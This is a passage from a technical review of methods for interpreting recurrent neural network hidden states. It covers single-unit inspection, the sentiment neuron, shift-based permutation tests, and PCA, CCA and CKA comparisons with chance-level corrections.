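Besides noise, penalties on weights or activity can affect where activity goes. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that had to reproduce a number after a delay, with the length of the readout weights fixed at 1. When they penalised large weights, the best solution held the number along a single direction, the same one the readout used. When they penalised activity instead, the number passed through a chain of directions and grew on the way, reaching full size about when it was due. Most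 of the variance was then along the readout direction, but a disturbance early in the delay changed the output most if it hit the small components further up the chain. These components carry the memory, although they could easily be mistaken for noise. The chain also amplifies noise, which makes this solution fragile, and Qian and Pehlevan show that there is generally a trade-off between robustness to noise and low activity.

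### How much runs differ

If the largest components don't have to produce the output, the task constrains them less. Schuessler and colleagues compared five networks per task in each regime. Because the numbering of units is arbitrary, they rotated one network's activity to match another's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch.

Aligned networks resembled each other more than oblique ones did on every task. The gap was largest on the cycling task, where three aligned networks traced nearly the same path apart from rotation, while three oblique ones moved in visibly different ways and at different frequencies. It was smallest on the flip-flop task, in which the network remembers the sign of the latest pulse on each channel. There the oblique networks were noisier but did not obviously differ in kind. The size of the readout weights thus makes variety between networks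 possible, and the task affects how much of it appears.

The variety probably arises because training first produces small, unstable solutions that depend heavily on the random initialization. Stable solutions then grow out of them and can keep their peculiarities. Schuessler and colleagues offer this as a rough account and leave the details open.

Researchers can also train networks to find different solutions to the same task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. The later networks solved the same tasks but kept information in directions that changed over time, whereas ordinary training tends to produce stable states that hold it. Many patterns of activity can therefore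 give a low error, and the need for a penalty suggests that ordinary training finds only some of them. Methods based on principal components, and related methods, can help separate the activity that training runs share from the activity they don't.

### Differences that the output cannot show

Two networks can also differ in their weights while doing exactly the same thing. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analysed a case simple enough to list every such difference. The network is linear, has $N$ units, and takes one input number $x$. In continuous time its equations are

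$$\dot h = -h + \tfrac{1}{N}\,u\,(v \cdot h) + m\,x, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{N}\,w \cdot h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the state changes. The input enters along the vector $m$. The recurrent weights are a single rank-1 piece, which measures the state along $v$ and writes along $u$. Since nothing ever writes in any other direction, a state that starts at zero stays in the plane through $m$ and $u$ however many units there are, and two coordinates describe it: $h = a\,m + b\,u$.

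Write $\sigma_{vm}$ for the overlap $(v \cdot m)/N$, and likewise for the other pairs. The whole network reduces to

$$\dot a = -a + x, \qquad \dot b = -b + \sigma_{vm}\,a + \sigma_{vu}\,b, \qquad y = \sigma_{wm}\,a + \sigma_{wu}\,b$$

The four vectors have ten overlaps, counting each vector's overlap with itself, and only four of these affect the output. Ger and Barak call those four loss-visible, the loss being the error that training reduces. The other six are loss-invisible. They are the overlap of $m$ with $u$, the overlap of $v$ with $w$, and the squared lengths of all four vectors.

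For instance, if $m$ and $u$ are at right angles, doubling $u$ and halving the parts of $v$ and $w$ that lie along it leaves all four visible overlaps and every output unchanged. But the activity along $u$ doubles, and its variance quadruples. Lengthening $v$ in a direction at right angles to the plane doesn't change any unit's activity at any moment.

The invisible overlaps do affect later learning. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ partly along $u$, so a longer $u$ makes $\sigma_{wu}$ change faster. Ger and Barak built two networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones, and their outputs were identical, even with noise in the input. When both were then trained on a new task, computing a fading average of a random input, only one network's error stalled on a plateau.

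Invisible differences are different from unused activity. If the network had a second input, entering along a direction that neither $v$ nor $w$ responds to, the units would react to it and the reaction would fade without ever changing the output. Anyone who records the state can see this unused activity, and can remove it to confirm that nothing depends on it. In contrast, adding a component to $v$ at right angles to the plane does not affect the state while the network runs undisturbed, so recordings of such runs can't reveal it. A researcher can find the added component by pushing the state out of the plane along it, which changes $v \cdot h$ and therefore the activity along $u$, or by looking at the weights or training the network further. Comparing the weights of two training runs can therefore reveal differences that have no counterpart in the activity.

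In a nonlinear network, three of the six become visible: the lengths of $m$ and $u$, and the overlap between them. These three determine the size of each unit's value, which the squashing function responds to. The remaining three can still store a trace of the past. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical networks, trained the members of each pair on different tasks, and then trained all the networks on a common third task. With a little noise added to the overlaps, a classifier could identify a network's first task from the invisible ones, but did no better than chance with the visible ones.

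Noise during training can remove some of this freedom. In the linear network, noise in the target values made the invisible overlaps drift, and $u$ became shorter. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, studied noise in the hidden state itself. Without hidden-state noise, a linear network computes the same function after any invertible change of axes, provided the weights change to match. When the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, these versions no longer perform equally well, and training from small weights aligns the input, recurrent and readout weights with the least noisy direction. Unless the size of the weights is limited, noise also favours ever smaller readout weights and ever larger input weights.

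The count of four and six applies to a network whose recurrent weights are a single piece. The networks that Schuessler and colleagues trained in 2020 also had a full random matrix added to the learned pieces, and that matrix moves activity out of any such plane. Ger and Barak leave networks that combine both kinds of weights to later work.

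## Inspecting single units

The simplest way to look for signal in a hidden state is to plot one unit's activation as the network reads and try to identify what it tracks. There is some reason to expect this to work in an LSTM or GRU, because each unit has its own gate values, so a single unit can conveniently hold a feature for two hundred steps while everything around it changes. But superposition can spread features across many units, which makes single units harder to interpret. In practice, researchers have found a few units with striking behaviour among many they couldn't interpret, and the same kind of search also turns up units that match a feature by chance.

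### Units that follow quotations and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and in the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). Their best LSTMs had two or three layers of 512 units. To inspect a unit, they applied tanh to its cell-state value at each character of a passage and coloured the character by the result, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

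One unit started each line of text at a high value and decayed slowly until the next line break, so its value roughly tracked the position in the line. Others were on inside quotations, the conditions of "if" statements, or comments and strings. Another unit's value increased with deeper code indentation.

The quotation unit is the hardest to explain as coincidence. Training passed error signals back through at most 100 characters, yet the unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units learn from shorter quotations and then generalize to longer ones. An untrained network of this kind could hardly do the same, because its tiny starting weights put every forget gate near 0.5, which leaves almost nothing of a stored value after ten characters.

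They also measured how the gates behaved after training. Some forget gates were above 0.9 nearly all the time, which is consistent with storing values for a long time but doesn't prove it. A gate that stays at 0.9 loses more than 99% of a value within 50 characters. To keep half of a value for 230 characters, the gate has to average about 0.997, unless the network keeps rewriting the value.

The network's predictions give separate evidence of long memory. The researchers compared the LSTM with a model that sees only the last 20 characters. The LSTM gave a much higher probability to the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, and to the closing braces in the kernel code. For braces, its advantage was slight when the opening brace was within 20 characters, increased until the distance reached about 60, and then slowly declined. The LSTM therefore retains information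 over these distances, but the comparison doesn't show whether the unit in the picture stores it, because the researchers didn't switch that unit off.

The paper shows selected examples and gives no count. Karpathy roughly estimated at the time that about 5% of the units had learned something interesting and interpretable, which would be about 25 in a layer of 512. There was no rule for what counted, and the figure depends on what a person thinks to look for. People can look for patterns they have names for, such as quotations and brackets, but a unit that followed an unnamed mixture of patterns would have been counted in the other 95%.

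### LSTMVis as an algorithm

Colouring text shows one unit at a time, and somebody has to choose the unit. LSTMVis starts from the text instead. The user marks a stretch of words, from position $a$ to position $b$, and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool then collects every unit that is "on", meaning at or above the threshold, throughout the stretch:

$$S_1 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

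The user can also require units to be off on the word before or after the stretch. In Strobelt and colleagues' example, the stretch is "a little prince". Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 removes some units, and requiring units to be off on both sides removes more. The remaining units follow the pattern off, on, on, on, off.

Next the tool searches for other passages where the same units are on together. For each candidate passage, it collects the set $S_2$ in the same way, then ranks the passages by how many units $S_2$ shares with the original set. Ties go to the passage with fewer additional units on. The user sees the top 50, lined up with annotations such as parts of speech, and judges what they have in common.

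The definition counts a unit as "on" only when its activation is high, so a unit that marks noun phrases by dropping to −0.9 never enters $S_1$. Since the sign of a unit is arbitrary, the search can miss units that are just as informative as the ones it finds.

The first test used an artificial language of nested parentheses, at most four levels deep, in which each digit gives the current depth. The network was an LSTM with two layers of 300 units. Selecting the first characters of a level-four stretch picked out several units, which were also on in other level-four stretches of varying length. A unit could do this by simply responding to the digit 4, but these units also stayed on across an empty pair of parentheses, which contains no digit, so they probably tracked the depth.

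The second network, with two layers of 650 units, learned to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical annotations. Selecting "a very marked improvement", with the units switching off at its last word, returned only noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting a passage that starts with "has invited" returned verb phrases. Outside the tool, the researchers then computed $S_1$ for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the collection. A plot of the main principal components of these on-off patterns separated the two kinds of phrase. The plot is much better evidence than the 50 matches because it uses all the phrases. But noun phrases often begin with words like "the" and verb phrases contain verbs, so even an untrained network that only reacts to the current word might separate them to some degree, and the plot doesn't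 include such a network for comparison.

The third case used 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Single units turned on at the start of a common progression, stayed on through variations of different lengths, and turned off when the progression resolved.

Strobelt and colleagues found that single units with a clear meaning were rare in text and biological data, apart from a few that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. Such units were more common in data with regular long-term structure, such as the chords. Overviews of the whole state, such as projections and summary statistics, did little to reveal patterns in large datasets. The researchers wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis"; its purpose is to suggest what to test next.

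*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* describes a later program that plots the states of an LSTM text classifier at every step on a two-dimensional map and colours each point by the answer the network would give if the text ended there. A user can follow one film review across the map and see which word changed the predicted verdict. The colours make the overview more informative by showing how regions of the state relate to predictions, but they don't show what any single unit means.

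### How many units match by chance

LSTMVis reports which units fit the pattern. It doesn't report how many would have fitted if no unit had anything to do with the phrase, though that number is easy to estimate. Suppose each of 650 units is on 10% of the time. If every step were independent of the one before, the probability that a given unit shows off, on, on, on, off would be

$$0.9 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.00081$$

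and about 0.5 of the 650 units would match by chance.

Steps aren't independent, though. Gated units are built to hold their values. Suppose a unit that is on stays on at the next step with probability 0.8. It is on 10% of the time and switches off in a fifth of those steps, so it switches off at 2% of all steps. To keep the same average it must also switch on at 2% of all steps. The probability of the pattern is then

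$$0.02 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.00256$$

which gives about 1.7 matching units. If the units are independent of one another, there is an 81% chance that at least one matches a phrase picked at random.

| Pattern | Expected matches, independent steps | Expected matches, active units persist (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 0.65 | 42 |
| off, on, on, on, off | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| off, six times on, off | 0.0005 | 0.85 |

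When the neighbouring words are ignored, persistence raises the expected number of chance matches from less than one to 42. A unit that is on for exactly the six words of a phrase would be too unlikely to attribute to chance under independence, but with persistence, chance produces nearly one such unit per phrase on average.

A unit like this switches on 20,000 times in a million words, so its list of 50 passages will always be full, and a full list doesn't help to tell luck from structure. A user may well find something in common among the 50 best matches for a lucky unit, especially something ordinary. Many short stretches of newspaper English are noun phrases, for example, so the share of noun phrases in the list means little without the share among stretches chosen at random.

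Large sets are less likely to occur by chance. If 1.7 matches are expected and the units are independent, about one phrase in 600 will have seven or more. Real units often switch together, for example at the end of a sentence, so large sets are more common than that, and how much more common must be estimated from the data.

### Shifting the activity instead of shuffling it

A permutation test estimates the chance level from the network's own activity. The simplest version shuffles the unit's values across time steps, recomputes their agreement with the label (say, "inside a noun phrase"), and repeats this many times. But shuffling destroys the persistence of the unit's values, so the test compares a slowly changing unit with rapidly changing ones.

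In the unit above, values one step apart have a correlation of about 0.78, which falls by the same factor with each further step. If the label has the same persistence and no relation to the unit, the correlation between the two varies by chance about twice as much as it does in the shuffled version. A result three standard deviations from the shuffled mean, which should happen about three times in a thousand, then happens about one time in seven. The error is far larger for quotations of fifty characters or more.

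Shifting avoids this. Slide the unit's whole activity along the text by a random number of steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and compute the agreement again. The shifted unit holds its values exactly as long as the real one does, and only its alignment with the text is gone. If $k$ of $N$ shifted copies agree with the label at least as well as the real unit, the p-value (the probability of so good a match by chance) is

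$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

Neuroscientists also use this circular-shift test on recorded neurons, whose activity persists over time in the same way. *A Probabilistic Framework for Decoding Behavior From in vivo Calcium Imaging Data* recommends shifts for this reason and warns that randomising every data point inflates the significance of results. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats the method as a permutation test that allows only circular shifts.

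Neighbouring shifts of a time series resemble each other, so they aren't independent draws. To account for this, Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, compares the real alignment with shifts of up to $N$ steps in either direction and calls it significant at level $\alpha$ only if it ranks in the top $\alpha(N+1)$. With $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the real alignment must rank in the top 5 of 199 values, whereas a naive rule would accept about the top 10. The stricter rule has about half the power. It assumes that the shifted series is stationary, meaning its statistics don't drift over time. A book that turns from narrative to dialogue halfway through breaks that assumption, so shifting within chapters or documents is safer.

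The test must also correct for the number of unit-label pairs searched. With 650 units and 100 labels, there are 65,000 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so a p-value must fall below about 0.0000008. Reaching that takes at least 1.3 million shifts, more than a million-word text allows. *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans* avoids this problem by pooling the shifted correlations of all the worm's neurons into one chance distribution before applying the correction.

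An alternative is to shift all the units by the same amount, compute all 65,000 scores, and record only the best. After a thousand such rounds, the analyst knows how high the best score in the whole search tends to be by chance, and a unit counts only if it beats that. Using the same shift for every unit also preserves the tendency of units to switch together. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* applies one shift to all of a mouse's recorded neurons within a trial for the same reason. Slow units get more variable scores by chance than fast ones, so it is best to divide each score by the spread of that unit's own shifted scores before picking the best one. Otherwise, the slowest units will set the threshold for all the others.

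Checking a finding on held-out text takes less work than correcting for every comparison in the search, and it catches more errors. The analyst searches one part of the text, writes down the unit, the threshold and the proposed meaning, and then tests that claim on documents not used in the search. This reduces 65,000 comparisons to one. It also accounts for choices that nobody counts, such as moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 because the picture looks cleaner. The remaining comparison still needs a shift test, because the unit's activation is just as persistent in the new text.

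### Averaging a unit's response to each word

Instead of looking at a few passages, one can average over all of them. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, present RNNVis, a tool that describes a unit by the words that move it most. For each word $w$, it averages the change in the state over all $n_w$ places where the word occurs:

$$\hat s(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t=w}(h_t - h_{t-1})$$

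Unlike LSTMVis, RNNVis describes a unit by the few words that have the largest average effect on it, whether they raise or lower its value. For an LSTM, it measures this effect as the change in the cell state. It then sorts units and words into matching groups.

The groups made sense in an LSTM with two layers of 200 units trained on the Penn Treebank. Prepositions such as "with" and "for" were grouped together, and so were "would", "could" and "should". Two units responded to "buy" and "sell" with opposite signs. But Ming and colleagues found that the information was highly distributed. Each word generally changed almost every unit, and a unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. A list of the words that one unit responds to most strongly is therefore informative about that unit but omits most of the units that hold the information.

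Averaging can miss the very units that made Karpathy's pictures famous. Suppose a text uses the same mark to open and close quotations, and a unit goes up by 1 at the opening mark and down by 1 at the closing one. Its average response to the mark is 0, so it drops out of the mark's list even though it tracks quotations perfectly. RNNVis can also display the spread of responses, which would show two clusters, but only if the user thinks to open that view. Rare words cause the opposite problem, because an average over three occurrences can be large by chance.

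The tool helped find a fault in one model's training data. A GRU with 50 units, trained to classify restaurant reviews, did not respond strongly to "bad" or "worst". The expert who noticed this checked the data and found three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the model, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

### The sentiment neuron

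Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known single unit in a recurrent network through a different kind of search. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran labelled reviews through the network, took the final cell state of each, and fitted a linear classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

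Radford and colleagues fitted a sentiment classifier to the network's units with an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of every weight and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used "surprisingly few of the learned units", which led the researchers to one unit that followed sentiment closely. On the IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The researchers inferred that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

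When the unit was fixed at +1, the reviews the network generated were positive, and when it was fixed at −1, they were mostly negative. Some of the negative reviews still contained cheerful sentences. The unit therefore influences what the network writes, rather than just correlating with sentiment by chance.

The inference about "almost everything" was the weak part, because a unit can be enough for a task without being the only place that holds the information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by retraining the classifier on the same network's activity without the sentiment unit. They used single sentences from film reviews (SST and MR), product reviews (CR) and full-length film reviews (IMDB).

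| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, whereas accuracy would have fallen towards 50% if the unit had held nearly all the information. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained SST classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units each. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit alone, though only about one set in forty would have contained it. The random sets had an advantage, since they gave the classifier a hundred weights to fit instead of one, but the result still shows that sentiment was spread widely through the state.

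Some of their other results look like chance. They read the SST gain of 0.11 points as a sign that the unit interferes with the classifier, but the test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so the gain amounts to about two of them. They also removed each of the 4,096 units in turn and found one whose removal raised accuracy to 92.15%, but the best of 4,096 removals will usually look helpful by chance. Removing several such units together did not improve accuracy substantially, as one would expect if most of the individual gains were luck.

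In a test of the whole final state, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, about chance. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text stayed at 89%. This fits the original description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of the local mood, and means that its last value is a poor summary of a text whose ending doesn't match the rest.

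These results are compatible with the network using the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input but not from the network itself. Their experiment shows that other units also carry sentiment information, while the generated reviews show that the sentiment unit affects the output. The unit also wasn't a quirk of one training run, since a sentiment unit appeared with the opposite sign when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network, as it had in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia.

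### How researchers regard such findings now

Few researchers would now accept a hand-picked picture of a unit as evidence by itself. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that appeared to respond to emotional photographs. The researchers had deliberately skipped the correction for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components of its activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the usual 5% significance level.

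A correction for the number of tests removes that result, and the paper treats it as the easy case. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a randomised network. A shift test doesn't rule these out, because an untrained LSTM also reacts to its input. The activation of some of its units will really rise after a quotation mark, and the shift test will correctly give a significant result. To find out whether training produced the behaviour, the analyst has to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. The unit that kept track of a quotation for 230 characters would very probably pass this comparison, but a unit described only by the words it responds to might not.

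A match can pass both comparisons and still be misleading, because the unit may track something else that is correlated with the label, or the network may not use the unit. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports this kind of ambiguity in language models and protein models. It separates genuine mappings from false ones by changing the activity locally and measuring whether the expected effect follows. Radford and colleagues did something similar in 2017 when they fixed the sentiment unit's value. In later work on units that track singular and plural, researchers switched units off while the network ran.

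## Separating shared directions from run-specific ones

Because a feature can be spread over many units, as sentiment was in the network trained on Amazon reviews, researchers often look for directions in the hidden state rather than single units. There are infinitely many directions, so they need a rule for choosing some. They may pick those along which the state varies most, those that settle early in training, or those that reappear when they retrain the network. These properties are easy to measure, but none guarantees that the network uses a direction.

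### Principal components and where to cut

Principal component analysis (PCA) works on a table of hidden states with a row for each of $T$ steps and a column for each of $D$ units. After each unit's average is subtracted, the first component is the direction along which the rows vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to $D$ components. The components are the eigenvectors of the units' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

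PCA returns $D$ components in descending order of variance even if the table holds only random numbers, so the analyst has to decide where to stop. One approach is to keep enough components to cover a fixed share of the variance. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) kept 99%, on the grounds that many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. But the size a component can reach by chance depends on the number of recorded steps, and a fixed share doesn't adjust for that.

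Random-matrix theory gives a cut that does depend on it. Suppose the units were independent noise, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The true variance would then be $\sigma^2$ in every direction, but in a finite sample some directions vary more by luck, and PCA picks out the luckiest. For large $D$ and $T$, the largest eigenvalue comes out close to

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{D/T}\right)^2$$

With 650 units and 65,000 steps, $D/T$ is 0.01 and the threshold is $1.21\sigma^2$, so a component with 15% more variance than average is not evidence of structure.

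The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but neighbouring hidden states resemble each other. If each unit's values have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, 65,000 steps give about as precise an estimate of the covariances as 6,500 independent ones would. $D/T$ is then 0.1 and the threshold rises to about $1.73\sigma^2$. This is approximate because units differ in how long they hold their values. An analyst can instead measure the threshold by circularly shifting each unit's values in time by a different random amount, so that the units no longer vary together, and then repeating the PCA.

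Noise also hides real structure. PCA can distinguish a direction from noise only if the direction's true variance exceeds $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{D/T})$, which is $1.10\sigma^2$ for 65,000 independent steps and $1.32\sigma^2$ for 6,500. Suppose a direction varies like any other, except that it jumps by $5\sigma$ while a quotation is open, and that 1% of the text is inside quotations. The jumps raise its variance to about $1.25\sigma^2$. PCA would find this direction with 65,000 independent steps but miss it with 6,500, although the jump would be obvious if the hidden states were projected onto that direction.

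In a real hidden state, many components usually pass the threshold, because all the units respond to the same text. Passing shows that units vary together, but not that the network uses that shared variation.

### Variance is a weak guide to use

A component can account for much of the variance in a network's hidden states without affecting its predictions. For example, an LSTM's state might drift along one direction through every sentence and return at the full stop. If neither the readout nor any later update responds to that direction, removing it would not change the predictions.

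A small component can be essential, as in the oblique networks, whose output depends on directions with little variance. Small components can also hold a lot of information together. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a transformer with 768 units per layer, starting with the smallest. They then trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentences using the remaining components. Deleting the smallest 55% lowered its accuracy from 80% to 75%, and deleting 97% lowered it to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. This measures what information the components contain, not what BERT uses, but it is a good reason to examine small components before discarding them.

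### Canonical correlation analysis

PCA looks at one network. To compare two networks, one has to get round the fact that unit 12 in one has no connection to unit 12 in the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does this by comparing directions:

1. Run both networks on the same text and record their states at the same steps.
2. Find a direction in the first network and a direction in the second whose values have the highest possible correlation across the steps. This correlation is $\rho_1$.
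3. Find the next best pair, with the condition that each new direction is uncorrelated with the earlier one in its own network. This gives $\rho_2$.
4. Continue until the smaller network runs out of directions.

A computer gets all the pairs at once. If $\Sigma_{11}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ are the covariance matrices of the two networks' units and $\Sigma_{12}$ holds the covariances between them, the correlations are the singular values of

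$$\Sigma_{11}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{12}\,\Sigma_{22}^{-1/2}$$

The outer two factors rescale every direction to the same variance. As a result, reordering, rotating or stretching either network's state leaves the correlations unchanged, so CCA can match the same content in two differently arranged states. But a direction with a millionth of the variance of the largest one counts just as much. Raghu and colleagues therefore ran PCA first, kept the components that made up 99% of the variance, and applied CCA to those. They called the combination SVCCA.

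### Why few samples produce false agreement

CCA chooses $D$ weights on each side to maximize the correlation, so it finds some agreement between any two networks. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review of the mathematics, describes the Wachter distribution, the spread of correlations that independent data produce, and treats correlations beyond its edge as signal. For two unrelated networks of $D$ units each, with $c = D/T$, the largest correlation is near $2\sqrt{c(1-c)}$.

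A real correlation also has to exceed a critical value to stand out. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) concerns this value, which is $\sqrt{c/(1-c)}$ when both networks have the same width. The numbers for 650 units are as follows.

| Independent samples | Average correlation, unrelated networks | Largest correlation, unrelated networks | Weakest real correlation that stands out |
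|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6,500 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2,600 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 1,300 | 0.64 | 1.00 | none |
| 650 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

If the states persist as in the earlier example, the second row applies to a text of 65,000 words, and a top correlation of 0.6 between two networks is not evidence that they share a direction.

In the last row, every direction in one network has a perfect match in the other because a weighted sum of 650 units can reproduce any list of 650 numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes to the state, including CCA, gives the same score to all networks that have at least as many units as there are data points.

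Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between data points in one network with those between the same points in the other. CKA still gives meaningful scores when there are few data points, but it too has a chance level above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić calculated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that this level grows roughly in proportion to width divided by sample size. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the score further.

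Their remedy is to shuffle which data point in one network goes with which in the other, recompute the score many times, and take a high value of the shuffled scores, $\tau$, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

An analyst who reports the best score among many layer pairs must compare it with the best score among the same pairs in shuffled data. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, which weakened the apparent evidence that better models converge on the same representation. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each data point's nearest neighbours, so some of the convergence was real.

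Ordinary shuffling is as misleading here as it is for single units. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. For an RNN, this could mean swapping whole documents of equal length or shifting one network's states along the text.

Comparisons between runs also need the untrained control, here with both networks untrained, because two untrained LSTMs that read the same text will agree to some extent. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained image networks than between two trained ones.

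### Weighting the correlations

CCA returns a list of correlations, but researchers usually want one number, so SVCCA averages them. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) objected that an average counts every direction equally, although networks typically don't depend on all of them. They proposed weighting each correlation by how much of the network's activity its direction accounts for.

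Let $z_j$ be the list of unit $j$'s values over all the data points, and let $h_i$ be the values of the $i$-th canonical direction over the same points, scaled to length 1. The weight is

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k \tilde\alpha_k}$$

and the similarity is $\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i$. The inner product $\langle h_i, z_j\rangle$ is large if much of unit $j$'s activity lies along direction $i$. For instance, if two directions have correlations of 0.95 and 0.15 and the first has nine times the weight, the similarity is 0.87, where a plain average gives 0.55. The weights come from only one of the networks, so swapping the two can change the result.

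Morcos and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the shared structure. They generated 200 units at 2,000 data points, with random signals in 20 to 199 of the units and weaker noise in the rest. A second set of 200 units had the same signals, rotated, and fresh noise. As the share of noise units grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, and the weighted version was the most robust.

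Accidental correlation among the noise units also inflates the plain average in this setting. With 20 signal units, the formulas for chance agreement give an average of about 0.33, but the shared signals contribute only 0.10 of that.

The test favours the weighted method because the test's noise is always weaker than its signal. Morcos and colleagues justified this by noting that removing low-magnitude weights from a network often does no harm. In an oblique network, though, the output lies in small components, so the same weighting could give a low score to two networks that match in everything the readout uses.

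### Directions that settle early

Morcos and colleagues then used CCA to follow LSTM language models through training on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. They compared each layer's state at various points in training with its state at the end. When performance reached its final level, many of the canonical correlations were still well below 1, so much of the state was still changing without any visible effect on performance.

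To find out which parts of a layer were changing, Morcos and colleagues compared the layer early in training with the same layer halfway through. They took the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst, and checked how well the layer at other training times reproduced each set. The best-matching directions remained stable, while the layer soon stopped resembling the worst-matching ones. They concluded that the worst-matching directions "likely represent noise" and that the network learns what is critical to the task by about midway through training.

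Part of this result follows from how the directions were selected. The researchers chose the settled directions because they matched at the halfway point, so a good match up to that point is expected. Only the second half of training is a fair test. The directions stayed stable there too, so whatever they encode, the network learned it early and kept it.

The inference that unstable directions are unused is weaker. Performance can stay level because the network doesn't use a direction, or because it replaces one useful pattern with another that works equally well. CCA is unaffected by linear rearrangements of the state, so in the second case the content would have to change. For example, a direction that tracks the distance from the last comma might be replaced by one that tracks whether the clause has a verb yet. Both help predict the next word, and losing either might barely reduce performance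 if the other is present.

Average performance can also hide a direction that matters only occasionally. If a direction doubles the probability of the right word at one word in a thousand, the average loss improves by about 0.0007 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 1,000). That improvement is too small to see on a training curve, even though the direction is signal.

Stability doesn't prove that a network uses a direction either, since a network can encode something like word length throughout training without using it. The direct test would be an ablation, which means removing the 100 unsettled directions at the checkpoint where they exist, removing 100 settled ones for comparison, and measuring the damage. Correlations between checkpoints can't replace this test.

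Hidden states can also vary from word to word within a single run. Morcos and colleagues used CCA to compare LSTM states at different positions within 20-word stretches and found little similarity except between positions near the end. When they fed in the same word repeatedly near the start of a text, the states at successive steps were close to linear transformations of one another. After a long and varied text, the same repetition produced much less similar states. The preceding text therefore affects how the network's state changes from step to step.

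### Agreement between training runs

Retraining gives a different kind of evidence, because two runs share the task and the design but not the random starting weights. Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers this way and used SVCCA to find the directions the two networks had in common. Keeping only the top 25 of these directions in a layer of 512 units gave nearly the full accuracy without further training. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen units took far more than 25.

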